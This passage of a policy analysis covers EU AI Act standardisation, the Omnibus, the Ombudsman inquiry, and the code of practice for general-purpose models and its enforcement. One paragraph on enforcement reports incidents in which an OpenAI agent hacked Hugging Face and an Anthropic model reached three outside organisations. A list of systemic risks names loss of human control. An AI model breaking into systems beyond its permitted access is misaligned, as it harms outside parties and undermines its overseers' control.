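Gaps in the standards may also cost manufacturers money. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the AI Act allows this only when the manufacturer also follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements for such systems. No manufacturer could meet that condition in December 2026. Any that still cannot meet it in August 2028 will need a notified body to assess their products.

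### What became of the recommendations

Pouget and Zuhdi's main recommendation on risk assessment was that the Commission should consider issuing guidelines or common specifications on risks to fundamental rights. By July 2026, EU lawmakers were listing standards, common specifications and "alternative guidance" as late.

The Commission was late even with guidelines on the simpler question of which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission missed the 2 February 2026 deadline because it needed more time to incorporate stakeholders' comments. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, it published a draft shortly after 7 May. Such guidelines can establish that a company's CV software is high-risk, but they don't settle how to rate the harm to a rejected applicant.

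The Omnibus does make discrimination easier to measure. A provider can't compare scores between ethnic groups without knowing which applicants belong to which group, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Union has now extended this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. National bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. However, nobody has yet decided what should happen when a 20 percent gap is found.

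The article also recommended that standards bodies state which technologies each standard covers. An annex to the Omnibus now does something similar for notified bodies by sorting AI systems by technology. It has separate codes for machine learning on text, on images and video, on signals and audio, and on structured data such as tables, as well as codes for older rule-based systems, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body applying for authorisation must state which codes it wants to work under. The list could be a basis for the map of standards that Pouget and Zuhdi wanted, but it only determines who may assess an image recognition system, not which accuracy test they should use.

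The Commission must now ask the standardisation organisations, "without undue delay", for sector-specific documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and the law for their own product at the same time. This is close to what the article proposed. According to the recitals, however, these documents should build on AI Act standards that the Commission has cited. EN 18286 is the only one so far, so work on a combined standard for AI in medical devices, for example, has little to build on.

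Progress on expertise was even slower. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the EU to invest in AI experts for regulators and notified bodies, but Digital Watch reported in 2026 that several member states had not even designated their enforcement bodies. The recitals of the Omnibus call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise at the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises part of the Act, subject to the EU's budget procedure. National regulators, who will check most high-risk systems, have received no comparable commitment.

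The Omnibus mainly saves notified bodies time. Those already authorised under other product laws may assess high-risk AI in the same products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if an earlier review covered certain conditions in the AI Act. They must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The duties for such products begin about six months after that, so the arrangement mostly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment.

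### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, while JTC 21 was working on the drafts, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It said the Commission was doing too little to make the drafting process transparent, inclusive and accountable. It argued that private organisations were writing rules with potentially far-reaching effects, and that the public could see little of how they did so.

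The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked, among other things, whether the Commission had the expertise to review the substance of the standards and whether it would consider replacing deficient ones with common specifications. According to the Ombudsman's file, the Commission had already answered written questions from the organisation and met two of its representatives in January 2025. They discussed the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21.

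In its decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But the Ombudsman suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

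The finding resolves only part of the complaint, because a careful review by the Commission can catch a standard that contradicts the Act but comes after the experts have made their choices. Those experts may not discuss drafts in public, so outsiders have little chance to learn how the risk management standard will treat discrimination before its Enquiry. The faster procedure makes openness at that stage more important, because comments may come too late to change the first version.

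The Ombudsman could only address the Commission, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside its authority. A change in the law could go further. Adach (2026) reported for OpenForum Europe, in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's general law on standardisation, which the Commission uses to request standards such as those for the AI Act.

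## General-purpose models, from the article's third challenge to enforcement in 2026

A risk assessment for an infusion pump or for CV software starts from what the product is for. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models have no single purpose, because they can do many different tasks and companies build them into products of every kind. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Pouget and Zuhdi thought GPAI models posed an especially hard problem for product safety standards. The AI Act gives providers of these models separate duties.

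### Why these models resist standards

OpenAI trained GPT-4, a leading model when the article came out, to predict the next word in a text. An assessor can't work out from that goal which harms to look for, because the harms depend on whether the model is used in a hospital, a bank or a school. Risk management standards assume an intended use and some foreseeable misuse. When these are unknown, people turn to generic risks, such as hate speech or the leaking of memorised personal data. Pouget and Zuhdi expected such concerns to be hard to turn into practices anyone could verify. Much of the work would therefore fall to downstream developers, the companies that build products on someone else's model.

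The behaviour of GPAI models is also hard to predict, whereas safety standards for critical systems require predictable behaviour. The models' training data are too large and varied for anyone to examine properly, two similar questions can produce very different answers, and the models sometimes produce false statements that sound confident.

The remaining problem is the legal term "state of the art", which sets the level of protection that providers must reach. The Commission interprets it to mean well-established, proven techniques, excluding methods with "insufficient technological maturity". This suits infusion pumps, because engineers have decades of experience with them, but it creates a dilemma for GPAI models. The safety policies that leading companies submitted to the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 showed no consensus on the right approach. If the proven techniques are too weak, a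 provider can use all of them, meet the requirement and still release an unsafe model. Regulators could demand newer techniques, but nobody has yet established which ones work.

Pouget and Zuhdi used medical devices to show how much a narrow purpose helps regulators assess AI. From 2015 to March 2020, 240 AI-based devices in Europe received the CE marking, which indicates conformity with EU rules, although no standard covered AI in such devices. More than half were for radiology. Most did one narrow task and were trained on a well-defined, closed dataset, so regulators understood them well enough to assess them. The figure is evidence that regulators had confidence in the devices, but it doesn't measure how well they worked in hospitals. It also weakens the article's broader case a little, since the lack of AI standards did not keep narrow products off the market.

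### Predictability in the models of late 2026

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the claim that they are unpredictable needs to be tested on current models. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested how well models interpret satellite images of changing land by asking each model the same 226 questions three times. The six leading models each answered 11 to 28 questions (5 to 12 percent) correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. GPT-6 Luna, a much less accurate model, did so on 100.

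The leading models gave mixed results on 13.7 percent of the mapping questions, but on only 4.6 percent of the questions with answers computed from recorded data. Requiring all three runs to be right lowered their scores by 6.8 points on the mapping questions and by 2.4 points on the computed ones.

These rates may not carry over to software that only reads text. The test also repeated identical questions, so it doesn't show how much slight rewording would change the answers.

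Even so, the results support Pouget and Zuhdi's claim, since even the best models sometimes gave a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. But the test also measured this inconsistency, and a standard could do the same. It could require a product to pass 99 of 100 test cases in each of five runs, much as the EU's rules for HIV tests fix the number of experiments and the pass mark. The standard would have to be for a specific use, because a pass mark good enough for a recipe assistant could be dangerous in a clinic.

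### A clinic's software on another company's model

Suppose a company sells clinics a program that reads referral letters from family doctors and sorts patients into urgent and routine cases. The company bought two of the program's components, a small tool that converts dates into one format and a language model that runs on the model developer's computers.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, already requires device makers to assess the safety of any off-the-shelf or open-source software they build in. They start with the developer's documentation. If it is inadequate for the risk, they must add controls and carry out a detailed risk analysis and tests.

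The date converter is easy to assess because its documentation lists the formats it accepts, and the company can test each one. The model's documentation might describe the training data in general terms and give scores on public tests, but the company needs to know how often the model marks a letter as routine when it describes a possible cancer, a mistake that could kill a patient.

To estimate the likelihood, the company can collect old letters whose outcomes the clinic knows and run each one through the model several times with small changes in wording. It can also add a rule that sends every letter mentioning certain symptoms to a doctor, whatever the model's answer, and have a nurse check the routine pile. The company can do all of this without access to the model's internals.

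IEC 62304 therefore works better for GPAI than the article's general pessimism suggests, because a product built on a model has the intended use that the model itself lacked. But different companies now hold the knowledge and control. Functional safety standards typically assume that one developer controls the data, design and evaluation. The clinic's supplier controls none of these for the model itself, and it must repeat its tests whenever the model's developer changes the model. Pouget and Zuhdi were unsure how far such a company could correct bias or unreliability by fine-tuning (training the model further on the company's own examples).

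The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) divides the work by assigning each task to the party with substantially better information, capability or opportunity to act. Under this division, the model's developer would supply information about the model, and the clinic's supplier would assess the risks of using it to sort referral letters.

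Pouget and Zuhdi wanted standards to settle such questions. They made three recommendations:

- Standards bodies should state how far existing standards apply to GPAI models, perhaps in technical reports, which are quicker to write than standards.
- Standards should state how much access to a model they assume. They should also set common rules for what model developers disclose, and give downstream developers criteria for evaluating a model.
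- The Commission should encourage CEN and CENELEC to work with the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading model developers, and the AI Alliance, an industry body with a broader membership.

### A code where a standard might have been

None of the ten subjects in the European Commission's standardisation request is specific to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. As of May 2026, the Commission still described the standards in development as focusing "specifically on high-risk AI systems". For GPAI models, the EU chose a code of practice, a voluntary document providers can use to show they meet the Act's duties until a harmonised standard exists.

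The code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as adequate. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They took comments from model providers and civil society, so the companies contributed their knowledge to the rules by a different route from the one in the article.

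Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The Act's duties also apply to companies that do not sign.

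Downstream developers now get part of what Pouget and Zuhdi wanted for them. Every GPAI provider must give these developers certain information about its model, and the code includes a standard form for documenting it. Signatories have 14 days to answer requests for additional information, according to the law firm Freshfields, though the code also stresses the protection of trade secrets. Another law firm, Kennedys, notes that signatories must verify that what they document is accurate.

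The clinic's supplier can therefore ask whether the training data included medical letters in its language and expect a reply within two weeks. If the provider breaks the rules, the supplier can complain to the European Commission through a channel that opened on 31 July 2026. In its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the Commission promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints, which may deter a small company that depends on the model. The supplier still has no agreed criteria for testing the model on referral letters, because the code covers the duties of model providers.

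### Managing risk by capability

The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. In a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, the chapter's chairs said they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

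A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The chapter names four that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

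Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.

A hypothetical provider assessing the risk of cyberattacks from a model without an intended use first writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into a hospital's network. It then defines tiers by what the model can do. At the lowest tier, the model can explain known attacks. At the next, it can find new weaknesses with an expert's help, and at the highest, it can break into a well-defended network alone. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

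The provider tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and may enter both in a risk matrix like the pump maker's. It adds a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must take steps such as restricting or withholding the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

This is a good answer to the article's objection about purpose, at least for extreme harms that depend more on a model's abilities than on the product around it. But the chapter leaves the provider to define the tiers and justify the risk it accepts. Two companies could define the highest tier differently, and an auditor could only check that each had followed its own rules. The chapter is most exact about procedure. For example, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and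 ten days to report a death.

The chapter has less to offer on discrimination. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports that while the experts were drafting the code, people disagreed about whether it should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as rights violations. The paper found almost no reference to fundamental rights in the list of four risks. The text mentions non-discrimination among the examples providers should consider when they look for further risks, but a language model that marks down women's CVs is unlikely to meet the definition of a systemic risk. The company selling the CV software has to find and correct the problem.

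The code also departs from the Commission's narrow reading of "state of the art". Signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least" the state of the art, and the code also treats innovative measures that go further as appropriate. This removes one half of the dilemma, because a provider can't excuse an unsafe model by pointing to proven but weak techniques. The other half remains because the code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best at the time, so a handful of competitors largely decide what counts as best practice for one another.

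Commitment 8 is the part of the code taken most directly from older industries. It requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A large provider can meet this requirement by adopting a set arrangement that bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. This way, an executive who wants to release a model on time isn't also the one checking whether it is safe.

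The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, relates the code's rules on assigning responsibilities to best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into priorities and a detailed checklist. The code has borrowed a way of organising a company here, which is much easier to transfer than a test for whether a flow sensor works. The report also found that the code still needed clarification more than fifteen months after it came out, most of all in these rules, which are among its most detailed.

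### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for GPAI providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

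The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

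The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One plausible reason is that such incidents arose during testing, whereas the Act's duties concern models placed on the EU market. The code also covers development before release, but it is voluntary.

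Staffing also limits enforcement. The code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 shortly before enforcement began. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Because providers set their own risk tiers, enforcement depends heavily on whether these people can tell a sound justification from a weak one.

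### Speed and legal certainty

The best argument for a code is that it is faster to write and update than a standard. The experts wrote this one in about nine months, whereas EN 18286 took more than three years, and Pouget and Zuhdi noted that updating a standard often takes more than five. Parts of the code also change without an amendment, because best practice develops and each provider must reassess its safety framework at least once a year. The chairs also asked the Commission to review the code regularly, perhaps every two years, and to provide emergency updates in exceptional cases.

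The code gives providers weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard would. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. If the AI Office thinks a company's tiers for cyberattacks are too lenient, the company can show that it followed the code, but the burden of proof does not shift to the office as it would under a standard. Changes in best practice add to the uncertainty, since safeguards that met it in spring may fall short by autumn. Still, the Commission promises signatories more certainty than other ways of showing compliance would give them, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

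For the most advanced models this is a reasonable exchange. Few companies make them, most can afford lawyers, and a standard begun in 2023 would have dealt with models far less capable than those of 2026. But the clinic's supplier needs a reliable description of the model it buys and an agreed way to test that model on medical letters, and neither has to change with every new model. A harmonised standard could provide both, and would be most useful to small companies that cannot negotiate with a model's developer.
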